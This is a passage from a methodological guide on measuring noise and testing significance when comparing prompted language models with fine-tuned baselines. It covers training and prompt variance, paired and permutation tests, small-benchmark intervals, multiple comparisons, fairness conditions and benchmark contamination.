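- *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) adapted a model that handles images and text, using only a few training examples. Across three training seeds, the SD was between 12% and 43% of the mean score, depending on the dataset. Running one fixed checkpoint again with three generation seeds moved the score by at most 0.51 points.
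- *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026) found training noise no larger than prediction noise. Three trained copies had an SD of 0.3 points. Three evaluations of a fixed copy had an SD of 0.2 to 0.8 points on 83 problems from the AMC mathematics competition and 0.7 to 1.2 points on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, although each score already averaged 32 answers per problem.
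- *Memory or a Clock?* (2026) trained small agents to act in simulated grid worlds. Prediction noise accounted for 16% of the variance between seeds for agents with a memory and 37% for agents without one.

The amount of data probably explains much of the disagreement. A model's score varies a lot between training runs when it learns from a few examples, and between evaluation runs when it writes long answers to 30 problems.

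Prediction noise can also look like an effect of training. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) sorted training problems by whether a model could solve them, and found that the set of hard problems differed between models trained with different seeds. Sampling new answers from a single checkpoint reproduced about 81% of that difference. A researcher who compared only the different seeds would have attributed most of it to training.

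### The prompt as the prompted model's seed

The prompt affects the prompted model's results much as the training seed affects the baseline's. Two groups that fine-tune a model with the same recipe will usually get different weights, just as two groups that prompt the same model will write different instructions. The seed or prompt affects every question in a run, so repeating the run with the same one can't average out its effect.

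The nested formula works for prompts if *S* is the number of prompts and σ<sub>T</sub> is the SD between the prompts' long-run averages. If that SD were 2 points for the invented model, three runs with one prompt would estimate the model's accuracy across prompts with an SE of 2.2 points, slightly more than its lead over the baseline. One run with each of three prompts would reduce the SE to 1.5 points.

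A carefully tuned prompt is more like a hyperparameter than a seed, because authors write it to get good results and often revise it, whereas they normally pick a seed without thinking about it. There is no complete list of sensible prompts to sample from at random, so the measured spread depends on which variations the authors allow.

#### How many prompts are enough?

*ReliableEval* (Lior, Habba and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to choose the number of prompts. Researchers first decide which changes preserve a prompt's meaning. They then run a fairly cheap reference model on many random versions of the prompt, such as 100, and find the smallest number of versions that reliably gives nearly the same mean and variance as the full set. The paper suggests a margin of 0.01, or one point of accuracy, with a probability of at least 90%. Every model in the comparison is then run on that number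 of versions.

They tested five models on three benchmarks. For the two multiple-choice benchmarks, GPQA Diamond and MMLU, they varied the wording of the instructions, the order and labels of the answer options, and the separators between them. For SimpleQA, which consists of short factual questions, they varied the instructions, the solved examples and their order, and the questions themselves. The table gives SDs calculated from their reported variances.

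| Benchmark | Questions per version | SD across prompt versions, five models |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | 1.7 to 7.1 points |
| SimpleQA | 1,000 | 1.0 to 7.0 points |
| MMLU | 5,700 | under 0.7 to 5.6 points |

The number of versions needed depended on both the model and the benchmark. If scores are roughly normal, estimating the mean to within one point with 90% probability takes about 2.7 × SD² versions, with the SD in points. On GPQA Diamond that is about 8 versions for the steadiest model, 27 for a model with an SD of 3.2 points, and 138 for the least steady one, more than the 100 versions in the experiment. Llama 3.1 8B gave a safe upper estimate of the number needed for Llama 3.3 70B, so authors may be able to use a smaller model to choose the number.

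The model averaged 29% on 198 questions, with an SD of 7.1 points. If the answers to different questions had changed independently from version to version, the SD could not exceed about 3.2 points. Some versions must therefore have made many questions go wrong together, perhaps because the model answered in a form that the scoring software could not read. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) had a similar problem when it tested 15 small models with five prompt variants. It excluded the variant that changed the output format from its measure of spread, because that variant had interfered with the scoring on one benchmark.

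Authors can also reword each question separately. *The LALA Benchmark* (2026), a test of literary and linguistic analysis, followed Lior and colleagues in using up to ten versions of each of 222 questions, or 2,131 prompts per model. A Qwen model wrote nearly all of the versions. With this method, a lucky wording affects only one question, so much of the luck averages out within a run. An instruction shared by every question affects the whole score, and authors have to vary it separately.

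#### Changing the few-shot examples

The solved examples in a prompt, often called few-shot examples, are another choice that stays fixed over a run. According to Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, reordering them can change how models rank, even at temperature 0.

The SimpleQA results suggest that changing a prompt's examples and wording often has little effect on the spread. Each prompt version used a new draw of 1,000 questions from about 4,000, which alone would give an SD of about 1.2 to 1.4 points. Four of the five models had SDs between 1.0 and 1.7, so the prompt changes added little variation beyond what the choice of questions would explain. The fifth had an SD of 7.0, so some models are far more sensitive to these changes than others. Because the experiment changed the examples and wording together, it can't show which caused the large spread.

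### When retraining costs too much

Many groups train each system only once because their budgets don't allow more runs. Kirouane and Petrocheilos calculated that with an SD of 4.4 points, they would need about 11 seeds per recipe to detect their largest effect, 6.3 points, with 90% power, and about 40 to detect an effect of 3.2 points. Both were beyond their budget. Raoof and colleagues fine-tuned a model on each of 95 sources of training tasks, at 160 GPU-hours per model. Two more seeds per source would have meant 190 more training runs, or about 30,000 GPU-hours.

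Authors can still measure the noise from training seeds once. Kirouane and Petrocheilos report that their seed comparison took one extra training run and overturned five conclusions they had already written down. They recommend doing this before comparing recipes. A few seeds won't settle whether a 3-point gain is real, but they can show that a 3-point gain measured on one trained copy of each model means little.

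It isn't safe to borrow a noise figure from another study. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* notes that the variance depends jointly on the model, the tasks and the evaluation setup. The SD was about 1 point across the three copies that Raoof and colleagues compared, and 4.4 points across the three Greek copies.

The ideal procedure repeats everything for each score, including the hyperparameter search, which can take hundreds of training runs. Bouthillier and colleagues found that searching once and then varying all the other sources together, including the data split, the starting weights and the order of examples, came closer to the ideal than varying only some of them. This took 51 times less compute than the ideal procedure. By the nested formula, anything that stays the same in every copy adds an error that averaging can't reduce, so it helps to change as much as possible between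 copies.

Groups can also get repetition from models they have to train anyway. The only accuracy effect that held up in the Greek project, a difference of 6.9 points, came from a comparison across 15 separately trained models. It indicated that the half of the training data without written-out reasoning lowered accuracy. With that many models, one lucky seed is unlikely to have produced the effect.

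Some claims don't need retraining. If a company trains a model once and releases the weights, every user gets the same copy, so repeated runs are enough to measure how well it works. A paper that uses that copy to argue for a new training method also needs other seeds. Still, Raoof and colleagues' comparison of 95 sources shows that single copies can reveal large differences. Their standard errors cover only repeated runs and reach about 1.8 points on 100 software problems from SWE-bench Verified, where the models' scores ranged from 0% to 32%. Training noise is unlikely to explain a gap that large, though it could easily change the order of sources with similar scores.

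## How can one tell whether the difference between the two is real?

The prompted model leads the fine-tuned baseline by 2.1 points in the invented row. A significance test gives the probability, called the p-value, that noise alone would produce a gap at least that large if the two systems were equally good. Researchers usually call a difference significant when the p-value is below 0.05. A reader with only the printed table can test the run scores, but authors who kept the answers to each question can run a much better test.

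### Testing with only the table

Welch's t-test compares two means whose SDs may differ. It divides the gap by the SE of the gap:

$$t = \frac{\bar a - \bar b}{\sqrt{s_a^2/n_a + s_b^2/n_b}}$$

The squared standard error of the gap is the sum of 1.60²/3 = 0.85 from the prompted model and 0.60²/3 = 0.12 from the baseline. The standard error is therefore 0.99 points, and *t* is 2.07/0.99, or 2.1.

As with confidence intervals, the cut-off is higher than 1.96 when the SDs come from only a few runs. It depends on the degrees of freedom, a measure of how much data the SDs rest on:

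$$\nu = \frac{\left(s_a^2/n_a + s_b^2/n_b\right)^2}{\frac{(s_a^2/n_a)^2}{n_a-1} + \frac{(s_b^2/n_b)^2}{n_b-1}}$$

With three runs of each system, the degrees of freedom, ν, lie between 2 and 4. Here ν is about 2.5, because nearly all the noise comes from one system, so the cut-off for t is about 3.5. The t-value of the lead is well below that. The p-value is about 0.14, and the 95% interval for the true lead runs from −1.4 to 5.6 points.

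Many readers skip the test and check whether the ± ranges overlap. With SDs, the two ranges are 71.3 to 74.5 and 70.2 to 71.4, which just overlap. With SEs, they are 71.9 to 73.8 and 70.5 to 71.1, which are clearly apart. Since the same six scores can give either result, checking for overlap can't replace the test.

Overlap between error bars is an unreliable test of a gap because the standard error (SE) of the gap is smaller than the sum of the two means' SEs. If each mean has an SE of 1 point, the gap has an SE of 1.41. Bars of one SE stop overlapping once the gap passes 2 points, but noise alone produces a gap that large about 16% of the time. Bars showing 95% intervals overlap until the gap reaches 3.9 points, although a gap of 2.8 points is already significant at the 5% level. Standard deviation (SD) bars are the least useful, since they don't shrink as runs are added. With ten runs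 of each system and equal SDs, a gap of one SD is significant even though half of each bar overlaps the other.

Welch's test on run scores also treats the 500 questions as fixed, so it leaves out data noise. Wang gives an example with 100 true/false questions, where one model gets 50 right and the other 52, each giving the same answers on every run. Their SDs are zero, so *t* is infinite and the difference appears certain. But the number a model gets right on a fresh set of 100 questions typically varies by about 5, so a two-question lead is very weak evidence that one model is better.

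### Comparing question by question

Miller starts from the SE of each model's score across questions, which includes data noise. If the two models answered different questions, the variances add up:

$$\mathrm{SE}_{A-B} = \sqrt{\mathrm{SE}_A^2 + \mathrm{SE}_B^2}$$

One run at about 72% on 500 questions has a standard error of 2.0 points, so the gap between two such runs has a standard error of 2.8 points. Anyone who knows the number of questions can calculate this from a published table.

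It is too pessimistic when both systems answered the same questions, because hard questions lower both scores without changing the gap much. The remedy is a paired comparison. For each question, subtract the baseline's result from the model's. With right answers scored as 1 and wrong ones as 0, each difference *d* is 1, 0 or −1, and the mean of the differences is the gap between the scores. The SE of that mean is

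$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{Var}(d)}{N}}, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(d) = \mathrm{Var}(A) + \mathrm{Var}(B) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(A,B)$$

The covariance is positive when the two systems tend to succeed on the same questions, and the larger it is, the smaller the paired SE.

Suppose one run of the model gets 365 questions right and one copy of the baseline gets 355, close to their averages in the invented row. The 500 questions divide as follows.

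| | Baseline right | Baseline wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model right | 305 | 60 |
| Model wrong | 50 | 85 |

The gap is (60 − 50)/500, or 2.0 points. The differences are non-zero on 110 questions, so their variance is 110/500 − 0.02², or 0.22, and the paired SE is √(0.22/500), or 2.1 points. The unpaired SE would be 2.8 points, and reaching 2.1 without pairing would take about 920 questions instead of 500. Even with pairing, the lead is less than one SE, and its 95% interval runs from −2.1 to 6.1 points.

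Only the 110 questions on which the systems disagree are evidence of which one is better. If the two were equally good, each disagreement would be like a coin toss, and a split at least as uneven as 60 to 50 would come up about 39% of the time. This calculation is the exact form of McNemar's test. With 110 disagreements, the split would have to be at least 66 to 44 to be significant, a gap of 4.4 points.

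Pairing helps most when the two systems are very similar. *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) used McNemar's test to check whether more efficient ways of running a model make it less accurate. Storing some of Llama 3.1 8B's intermediate results in an 8-bit format lowered its accuracy by 0.79 points over 25,282 questions. Only the original model was right on 1,241 questions, and only the 8-bit version on 1,042. The paired SE was 0.19 points, against about 0.44 unpaired, and the p-value was 0.00002. Rerunning the unchanged model switched 331 answers between right and wrong, 163 one way and 168 the other, and the test correctly found no significant difference.

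Their test is one-sided because they were looking only for losses. A one-sided test halves the p-value, which is legitimate only if the researchers chose the direction before seeing the results.

Miller recommends publishing the paired difference, its standard error and the correlation between the two systems' results, which is 0.46 in the worked example. A reader can use the correlation to calculate the paired standard error from the two systems' separate standard errors.

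### Why extra runs help a comparison more than a score

Wang measured the paired SE for more than 100,000 pairs of models on many benchmarks and found a simple pattern. For pairs with similar scores and one answer per question, the variance of the difference is about the same as the variance of a single model's score:

$$\mathrm{Var}(A-B) \approx \mathrm{Var}(A) = p(1-p)$$

where *p* is the model's accuracy. An unpaired comparison has twice that variance, so pairing typically removes about half. For the invented row the rule gives an SE of 2.0 points, close to the 2.1 in the worked case. A reader without the individual answers can therefore estimate that a single-run lead on 500 questions has to be about 4 points to be significant.

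Wang explains the pattern with a model in which both systems have the same probability of answering any given question correctly, and most of those probabilities are near 0 or 1. Half of the unpaired variance then comes from differences in question difficulty, which cancel in a paired comparison, and the other half comes from randomness in each answer. The pattern is weaker for systems that score near chance on multiple-choice tests such as MMLU, where the paired variance is closer to the unpaired variance. All the data come from benchmarks that mark answers right or wrong, so the pattern may not hold for other kinds of score.

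HumanEval, with its 164 programming problems, shows how much the method matters. The table is for a model with 50% accuracy.

| Method | SE of the gap | Smallest significant gap |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one run | 6 points | 11 points |
| Unpaired, averaged over many runs | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, one run | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, averaged over many runs | 1–2 points | 2–4 points |

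Averaging over runs helps a paired comparison so much because pairing cancels the effect of example difficulty, which is common to both models. The remaining variation is mostly prediction noise, which extra runs reduce.

On MATH500, the standard error (SE) from data noise in a paired comparison was typically less than half the SE from prediction noise, so averaging many runs would cut the SE of the gap by more than half. Wang used SWE-bench Verified to compare two training runs that started from the same checkpoint, and found no meaningful difference in an unpaired analysis. The gap was 1.7 SEs in a paired analysis and 3.5 SEs when the paired analysis also averaged over five successive checkpoints.

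A statistically significant gap may still be too small to matter, because with enough runs almost any consistent gap becomes significant. Suppose one model has a 60% chance of answering each of 100 true/false questions correctly and another has a 61% chance. Enough runs will show that the second is better, even though taking a majority vote over many answers would bring both models close to 100%.

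### Combining questions, runs and training seeds

The prompted model's prediction noise, the baseline's training noise and data noise all affect the lead in the invented row. The lead's paired variance is 2.1², or 4.4. If the 60-to-50 split is typical of the two systems, prediction noise contributes 1.6², or 2.6, and training noise 0.6², or 0.4, which leaves 1.5 for data noise. Averaging over three runs of the model and three copies of the baseline divides the prediction and training variances by 3.

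| Source of noise | Contribution to the SE of the lead |
|---|---|
| Prompted model's answers (three runs) | 0.9 points |
| Baseline's training (three seeds) | 0.3 points |
| Choice of questions | 1.2 points |
| All three together | 1.6 points |

The lead of 2.1 points is thus about 1.3 SEs, with a 95% interval from −1.0 to 5.1. With unlimited runs and seeds, the SE would still be 1.2 and the lead would be 1.7 SEs. On these assumptions, repetition alone could never make the lead significant as a claim about questions of this kind, so the test would need more questions.

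In practice, authors can estimate the combined SE directly from their results, and there are a few ways to do it.

The simplest method is to subtract the baseline's average over its three copies from the model's average over its three runs on each question, then calculate the SE from the 500 differences. This covers data noise and prediction noise. It can miss training noise, because the formula is valid only if luck on one question is independent of luck on the next, and a lucky seed may improve many answers at once. Wang compared pairs of models that differed only in their training seed. If seeds acted like independent luck on each question, 5% of the pairs would differ significantly at the 0.05 level. Clearly more did on the NQ benchmark, and fewer did on HellaSwag. A paired test on a single copy of each system can therefore find a real difference between the two copies that is only weak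 evidence of a difference between their training methods.

A two-level bootstrap deals with this by treating seeds and questions as separate samples. Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, developed one, the Multi-Bootstrap, alongside their BERT models. A bootstrap imitates a repeat of the experiment by drawing from the data in hand, allowing the same item to come up more than once. For the invented row, one round would go like this:

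1. Draw three of the baseline's three copies at random, with repeats allowed, and three of the prompted model's runs in the same way.
2. Draw 500 of the 500 questions, again with repeats, and use the same draw for both systems.
3. Calculate the gap between the two averages on the drawn questions.

After several thousand rounds, the middle 95% of the gaps form the interval. Each round draws the same questions for both systems, which keeps the comparison paired. If the two systems were modified versions of the same pretrained copies, their seeds should also stay paired. If their seeds are unrelated, as in the invented row, the procedure draws each system's seeds separately and assumes that they are uncorrelated. Sellam and colleagues consider this safe, since it makes the interval too narrow only if a good seed for one system tends to be a bad seed for the other.

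Three seeds are very few for a bootstrap. One resample in nine contains the same seed three times, and on average the resamples understate the variance due to seeds by a third. The bootstrap works better with ten or more seeds.

The most flexible option is a mixed-effects model, a regression that estimates the effect of each system while treating questions and seeds as random draws from larger populations. In *Towards Inferential Reproducibility of Machine Learning Research*, Hagmann, Meier and Riezler (2023) fit such a model to evaluation scores with and without a term for the system, then use a likelihood ratio test to check whether the term improves the fit by more than chance would. The model can also include variation in training settings and show whether one system is better only on certain kinds of input.

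It is easy to misspecify the statistical model. In *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, Mandujano Reyes (2026) first grouped the questions only by subject and got a standard error of 1.57 points for the gap between two language models, about what an unpaired test would give. Adding a term for each question lowered it to 1.30, close to the 1.28 from a direct paired calculation.

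When a benchmark's questions come in related groups, the analysis needs a term for the groups. The DROP benchmark has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and a model that misreads a passage is likely to get several of its questions wrong. When Miller allowed for this, the standard error of one model's score rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points.

### Counting repeated answers as new evidence

Pooling the answers from all the runs, as if each came from a different question, distorts p-values as well as intervals. Kübler and colleagues imagine running a benchmark repeatedly at temperature 0 and getting identical answers each time. The reruns add no information, but the p-value falls towards zero.

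In the worked case, the 60-to-50 split has a p-value of 0.39. Counting the same results ten times would make the split 600 to 500 and lower the p-value to about 0.003. Five copies would bring it below 0.05. Real reruns are not identical, so the distortion is smaller, but it still makes the p-value too low.

To fix this, they average each question's results first and then use a permutation test. The test repeatedly flips the signs of the differences at random and recalculates the mean. If the two systems were equally good, the real mean would look like any of these recalculated means, so the p-value is essentially the share of them that are at least as large as the real one. The test doesn't assume a normal distribution, so it is valid for any number of questions.

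They applied it to OpenAI's 20-billion-parameter open model, using a test suite that puts each question to the model 24 times. The unchanged model scored 0.47 points higher when rerun, and the test found no loss of accuracy. Cutting the maximum length of text the model could handle from 128,000 tokens to 32,000 lowered its score by 7 points, with a p-value of 0.00001, the smallest that 100,000 shuffles can produce.

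### Small benchmarks

The formulas with 1.96 rely on the central limit theorem (CLT), under which the average of many independent values follows a bell curve. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated benchmarks of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions with known true accuracy. Even with 100 questions, the usual 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals were also too narrow.

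The formula fails most clearly when a score is near 0% or 100%. If a model gets 20 out of 20 questions right, the formula gives an SE of zero and an interval from 100% to 100%. The Wilson interval, which is better for proportions and included in standard software, runs from 84% to 100%.

For comparing two models, Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian calculation that treats every accuracy from 0 to 1 as equally likely before seeing the results. If a model gets *S* of *N* questions right, its accuracy then follows a Beta distribution with parameters 1 + *S* and 1 + *N* − *S*. Software draws a few thousand values from each model's distribution and subtracts one model's values from the other's. If one model solves 24 of 30 competition problems and another solves 20, the gap is 13 points. The calculation gives about an 87% chance that the first model is really better, and a 95% interval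 for the difference from roughly −9 to +34 points.

This version ignores pairing. Bowyer and colleagues also provide a paired version, which gives narrower intervals but takes more code. Bayesian methods are often criticized because their results depend on a starting assumption. Bowyer and colleagues tested cases where that assumption was wrong, such as when the models were known to be strong, and the Bayesian intervals generally still did no worse than the CLT ones.

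The exact form of McNemar's test also works on small benchmarks, but it needs enough questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. If there are five such questions and the same model is right on all five, the two-sided p-value is 0.06. With six out of six, it is 0.03. On a benchmark of 30 problems, two good models may differ on fewer than six.

### Many comparisons at once

A test at the 0.05 level finds a false difference in 5% of comparisons between equal systems. A results table usually allows many comparisons, so some of the "significant" differences are likely to be false. Mandujano Reyes simulated four equally good models answering the same 400 questions. Testing all six pairs produced at least one false difference 19% of the time. The rate would have been 26% if the tests were independent, but each model appears in three of them.

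The Bonferroni correction divides 0.05 by the number of comparisons. With six pairs, a p-value has to be below 0.0083 to count as significant. In the simulation, this lowered the false-alarm rate to 4%. Holm's method is a little less strict: it divides 0.05 by six for the smallest p-value, by five for the next, and so on, stopping at the first p-value that fails. A third approach is to test first whether any of the models differ, and to compare pairs only if that test is significant.

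Mandujano Reyes then compared six real models of about 7 billion parameters on 1,497 MMLU-Pro questions, where their scores ranged from 23.8% to 29.1%. Five of the 15 pairs differed significantly before correction and three after it. One of those three narrowly missed significance under the mixed-effects model, with a p-value of 0.0034 against a threshold of 0.0033.

The same problem arises when a paper compares two systems on many benchmarks. With ten independent benchmarks, the chance of at least one false difference is 40%. If the paper claims that the new system is better in general, researchers can combine the benchmarks into one test. Kübler and colleagues tried three ways of doing this.

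- Adding up the disagreements from all benchmarks works best when the difference is similar everywhere.
- Testing only the benchmark with the most striking difference, with an allowance for having picked it, works best when a single benchmark is affected.
- Fisher's method, which combines the p-values, falls between the two. Three benchmarks with one-sided p-values of 0.10 each give a combined p-value of 0.03.

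Authors should choose the method before they see the results, since trying all three and reporting the best one brings back the original problem.

### One run against a baseline with several

Sometimes authors have several runs of the baseline and only one of the new system, usually because runs are expensive. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents*, faced this when they tested ways to make coding agents cheaper. Running everything three times would have cost about $7,500, so they ran each baseline three times and most of the modified agents once. They assumed that a modified agent has the same SD, *s*, as its baseline. With *R* runs of the modified agent, the SE of the gap is

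$$s\sqrt{\frac{1}{R} + \frac{1}{3}}$$

For one run this is 1.15*s*. They called a change robust if it was more than 1.645 SEs, which comes to 1.90*s*.

The one-sided cut-off is 1.645 standard errors (1.90*s*) when the SD is known exactly, but 2.92 standard errors (3.4*s*) when it is estimated from three runs. In the second case, a system no better than its baseline would beat it by more than 1.90*s* about 12% of the time, not 5%. The thresholds for the share of tasks solved ranged from 1.65 to 7.6 points, depending on how far apart the three baseline runs happened to be.

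They checked the assumption of equal SDs by running nine of the modified agents three times each. The SD of the share of tasks solved was between 0.17 and 1.33 times the baseline's. The SD of cost was similar to the baseline's or lower, except in one case where it was 2.4 times as large. When they raised all the borrowed SDs by half, every change they had called robust from a single run remained so.

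The assumption is reasonable for two versions of the same agent, but it would fail for the invented row. The baseline's SD of 0.6 gives a threshold of 1.1 points. A single run of the prompted model could have shown a lead of 0.4, 2.2 or 3.6 points, and two of those three exceed the threshold. But the prompted model's own SD is 1.6, so the SE of a single-run lead is about 1.6 points, not 0.7.

If only four runs are possible in total, running the model once and the baseline three times is the worst way to divide them. Two runs of each would lower the SE of the lead to 1.2 points, and three of the model and one of the baseline would lower it to 1.1, because the model is noisier and so benefits more from repetition.

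## Which conditions must be equal for the comparison to be fair?

A small spread across repeated runs does not show that a comparison is fair. In *Fine-Grained Japanese Clinical Named Entity Recognition*, Han, Yagahara and colleagues (2026) trained models to find clinical terms in Japanese case reports and sort them into 113 categories. They fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available language model, with three seeds. When its answers were cut off at 900 tokens, too few to list all the terms in some sentences, it scored 82.9 ± 0.3 on F1, about the same as a fine-tuned Japanese BERT (83.6 ± 0.4). With a limit of 4,096 tokens, the same three trained copies of Llama scored 91.4 ± 0.4.

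This token limit was the same in every run, like the memory limits on agents described earlier, so the spread across runs did not reflect its effect.

### Two questions that need different comparisons

When the question is which system is better for a user, the systems don't need equal training data or development budgets, because the user is choosing between finished systems. The comparison should use the kind of input the user will have, and should measure cost and speed as well as accuracy. *Detecting Churn Intent in Customer Chatbots* (2026) cites a study of customer-service chatbots by Arora and colleagues (2024), in which the best language models beat a small trained classifier by about 8 F1 points, but the classifier was about 56 times faster. Either could be better for a company, depending on how many messages it handles.

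To test whether prompting or fine-tuning is better in general when resources are equal, researchers have to remove differences in data and effort, which would make the result hard to interpret. They can't equalise everything, since a language model's developer has already spent far more on its training than anyone will spend on the baseline. A paper that makes this kind of claim should therefore state which resources it held equal.

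*Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?* (2026), a guide for political scientists, compares a fine-tuned model with commercial language models on the same 2,000 records. ConfliBERT, a small BERT model for texts about political conflict, got 79.7% right after fine-tuning, and the best commercial language model got 65.9% with a plain prompt. This result is useful to a researcher who already has labelled records, but it doesn't show that fine-tuning is the better method. The language models saw no labelled examples, and according to the guide, better prompts would probably improve their results. The guide adds that improving prompts for weeks may be as much work as fine-tuning.

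The table lists the conditions that most often differ between a prompted model and a fine-tuned baseline.

| Condition | Side it favours | What equalises it |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled examples seen | usually the baseline | the same examples for both, or a score at several amounts of data |
| Effort spent on tuning | usually the authors' own system | the same number of tries or hours for each |
| Data used for tuning | the side that used more of it, or used test questions | one shared set, separate from the test |
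| Test questions in the training data | usually the language model | questions written after its training ended |
| Limit on answer length | the baseline, if the limit is short | a limit that almost no answer reaches |
| Attempts per question | the side that gets more | one attempt each, or the same budget for both |
| Unreadable answers | the baseline if they count as wrong, the language model if they are dropped | the same total number of questions for every system |
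| Choice of test questions | the baseline if they resemble its training data | the same questions for both, and a second set from elsewhere |

### Labelled examples

A prompt can hold a handful of solved examples, while a fine-tuned baseline may learn from thousands. Han and colleagues also tried nine language models with no fine-tuning. Their zero-shot prompt contained instructions and a list of categories but no solved examples. The best model scored 33.7, against 83.6 and 84.1 for two BERT baselines trained on 1,672 labelled sentences. Much of that gap probably comes from the labelling rules. For example, the corpus distinguishes a finding about the patient from one about somebody else, and a model that has never seen a labelled sentence has to infer how the annotators separated the two.

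Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet*, measured how much of such a gap disappears when both sides get the same data. They predicted income, reoffending and loan default from tables of personal records, using methods designed to reduce bias against particular groups. GPT-4o-mini, a small commercial language model, was given 16 examples in its prompt. Traditional classifiers, such as logistic regression, were trained on 80% of each dataset, or more than 30,000 people for the income data. Across six tasks, the classifiers averaged about 76% accuracy and the language model about 69%.

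They then fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on the full training sets, and average accuracy rose to about 77%. The original gap therefore reflects access to data more than the type of model. Even so, the fine-tuned models were not clearly ahead of the traditional classifiers. They were significantly better in 9 of 24 comparisons of predictive performance and in none of 18 comparisons of fairness between groups. Fine-tuning also cost about $8 and took about an hour per task and method.

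A prompt has limited room, so both sides can't always be given the same examples. The alternative is a learning curve, which plots the baseline's score against the number of labelled examples it trained on and shows where it overtakes the prompted model. *Comparing Specialised Small and General Large Language Models on Text Classification* (2024) did this for eight tasks and found that a small fine-tuned model needed about 100 labelled examples on average to match a prompted one. That number rose by 100–200% when the study allowed for variation in performance.

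The number of labelled examples a trained baseline needs to overtake the model it is compared with depends heavily on the task. *OpenAI Privacy Filter* (2026) tested a model that finds personal information in text, used as released. A multilingual relative of BERT overtook it after 100 labelled examples in French, German and Spanish, about 500 in English and about 1,000 on medical text. In *Rules of Thumb for Decision Models* (2026), a prompt led the best of about 20 trained classifiers by 14.6 points at a label budget of 1, 8.1 points at 5 and 1.1 points at 100. On a set of banking queries, the prompt fell behind the best classifier from a budget of 20.

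An author could therefore report a large lead, a small lead or a loss for the same two methods by choosing how much data the baseline gets. The invented row doesn't give the size of the baseline's training set. If the baseline trained on 50 examples, a lead of 2.1 points is very weak evidence about which method would work better for a user with 5,000 examples.

### Effort, and the data used for tuning

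Authors usually know their own system better than the baseline and spend more time improving it. They can improve the prompted model by rewriting the prompt and the baseline by trying different hyperparameters. Either can change a score by more than the lead in the invented row.

In *Measuring and Evaluating the Performance of Generative AI Models for Scam Detection* (Topcuoglu, Akhavani and colleagues, 2026), BERT's score ranged from 36% to 59% across eight combinations of hyperparameters, so trying only the worst combination would have produced a far weaker baseline. Adding a list of common signs of a scam to the prompt also changed scores, raising Llama 3.1 8B's from 50% to 57% but slightly lowering the best OpenAI model's.

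A prompt written for one model can lower another's performance, so using the same prompt for every system doesn't make a comparison fair. In *Detecting Spin in Clinical Trials with Large Language Models*, Ajdovec, Robnik-Šikonja and Šuster (2026) reworded their prompt to prevent one type of mistake they had found in the output of OLMo, an open language model. OLMo's F1 rose from 72 to 75, but Llama's fell from 68 to 49 with the same prompt because Llama followed the new instruction too strictly and rejected most of the true matches.

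*Optimization before Evaluation* (2026) used software to search for a good prompt for each model separately, then compared the resulting rankings with those from the default prompts. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones, averaged below 0.5. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) studied embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers. In its simulation, giving one model its best prompt and leaving the others with the default was enough to change the leaderboard. A results table has the same problem when researchers refine their own prompt but run the baseline with its default settings.

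An equal budget is easy to define when both systems go through the same kind of search. It is harder to define here, because trying a prompt takes a few minutes of somebody's time and a pass over some questions, while trying a learning rate takes a training run. Authors can at least report the number of tries for each system. Readers can then compare the systems at the same number of tries, using the curve that Dodge and colleagues proposed, which plots the expected best score against the number of tries.

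The questions used to choose between tries matter as much as the number of tries. Choosing the best try on the test questions inflates its score. Choosing on other labelled questions is legitimate but uses up labels. *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification* (2026) points out that picking a prompt on labelled data breaks the zero-shot assumption. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (2026) cites a similar problem with learning from only a few examples, where results look too good if researchers use a large labelled set to choose the model.

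Ajdovec and colleagues did not fine-tune a model, but they disclosed that they used 300 labelled pairs, 100 to set the threshold for a match and 200 to choose and improve the prompts. A fair baseline would be a classifier trained on the same 300 pairs.

The bias can also favour the baseline. Han and colleagues trained BERT for up to 250 passes over the data, using 88 held-out sentences to decide when to stop. They trained the language models for three passes with no such check.

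### Test questions in the training data

Contamination means that a benchmark's questions, or close copies of them, were in the model's training data. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists the usual routes. Web crawls pick up the benchmark's own files, or blog posts and teaching materials that discuss the questions. Datasets for fine-tuning chat models may include similar questions, and some developers add benchmark items to raise their scores.

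Contamination of the pretraining data with test examples usually favours the prompted model, because its developer trained it on a much larger and more recent part of the web. The pretraining data of a BERT model from 2018 can't include a benchmark from 2023. If the baseline is a fine-tuned language model, both sides may be contaminated.

Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, tested for contamination by showing models only the first 80% of each problem and letting them continue. Three Qwen models reached the right final answer on 58% to 60% of the problems in MATH-500, an older set. A small Llama model did so on 2.8%. On AIME 2025, which was new, the Qwen models did so on 0% to 3%.

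One objection is that a strong mathematics model might guess how a standard problem ends, and AIME problems are harder. Tu and colleagues checked a set of factual questions and found that the Qwen models had no consistent advantage in completing the text. A general ability to finish questions is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the models could still be better at finishing school mathematics problems.

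Developers can also search their training data. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes an open model whose developers scanned all of its training data for overlap with 208 benchmarks and removed the matches for the 18 benchmarks they report. At most 0.026% of the documents in any part of the data matched. The search looks for shared runs of words, so it misses paraphrased or translated questions.

Contamination does not always change the score much. *HRM-Text* (2026) splits the DROP reading benchmark by how much of each question appeared in the training data. Its model scored 81.1 on the clean questions and 82.3 overall.

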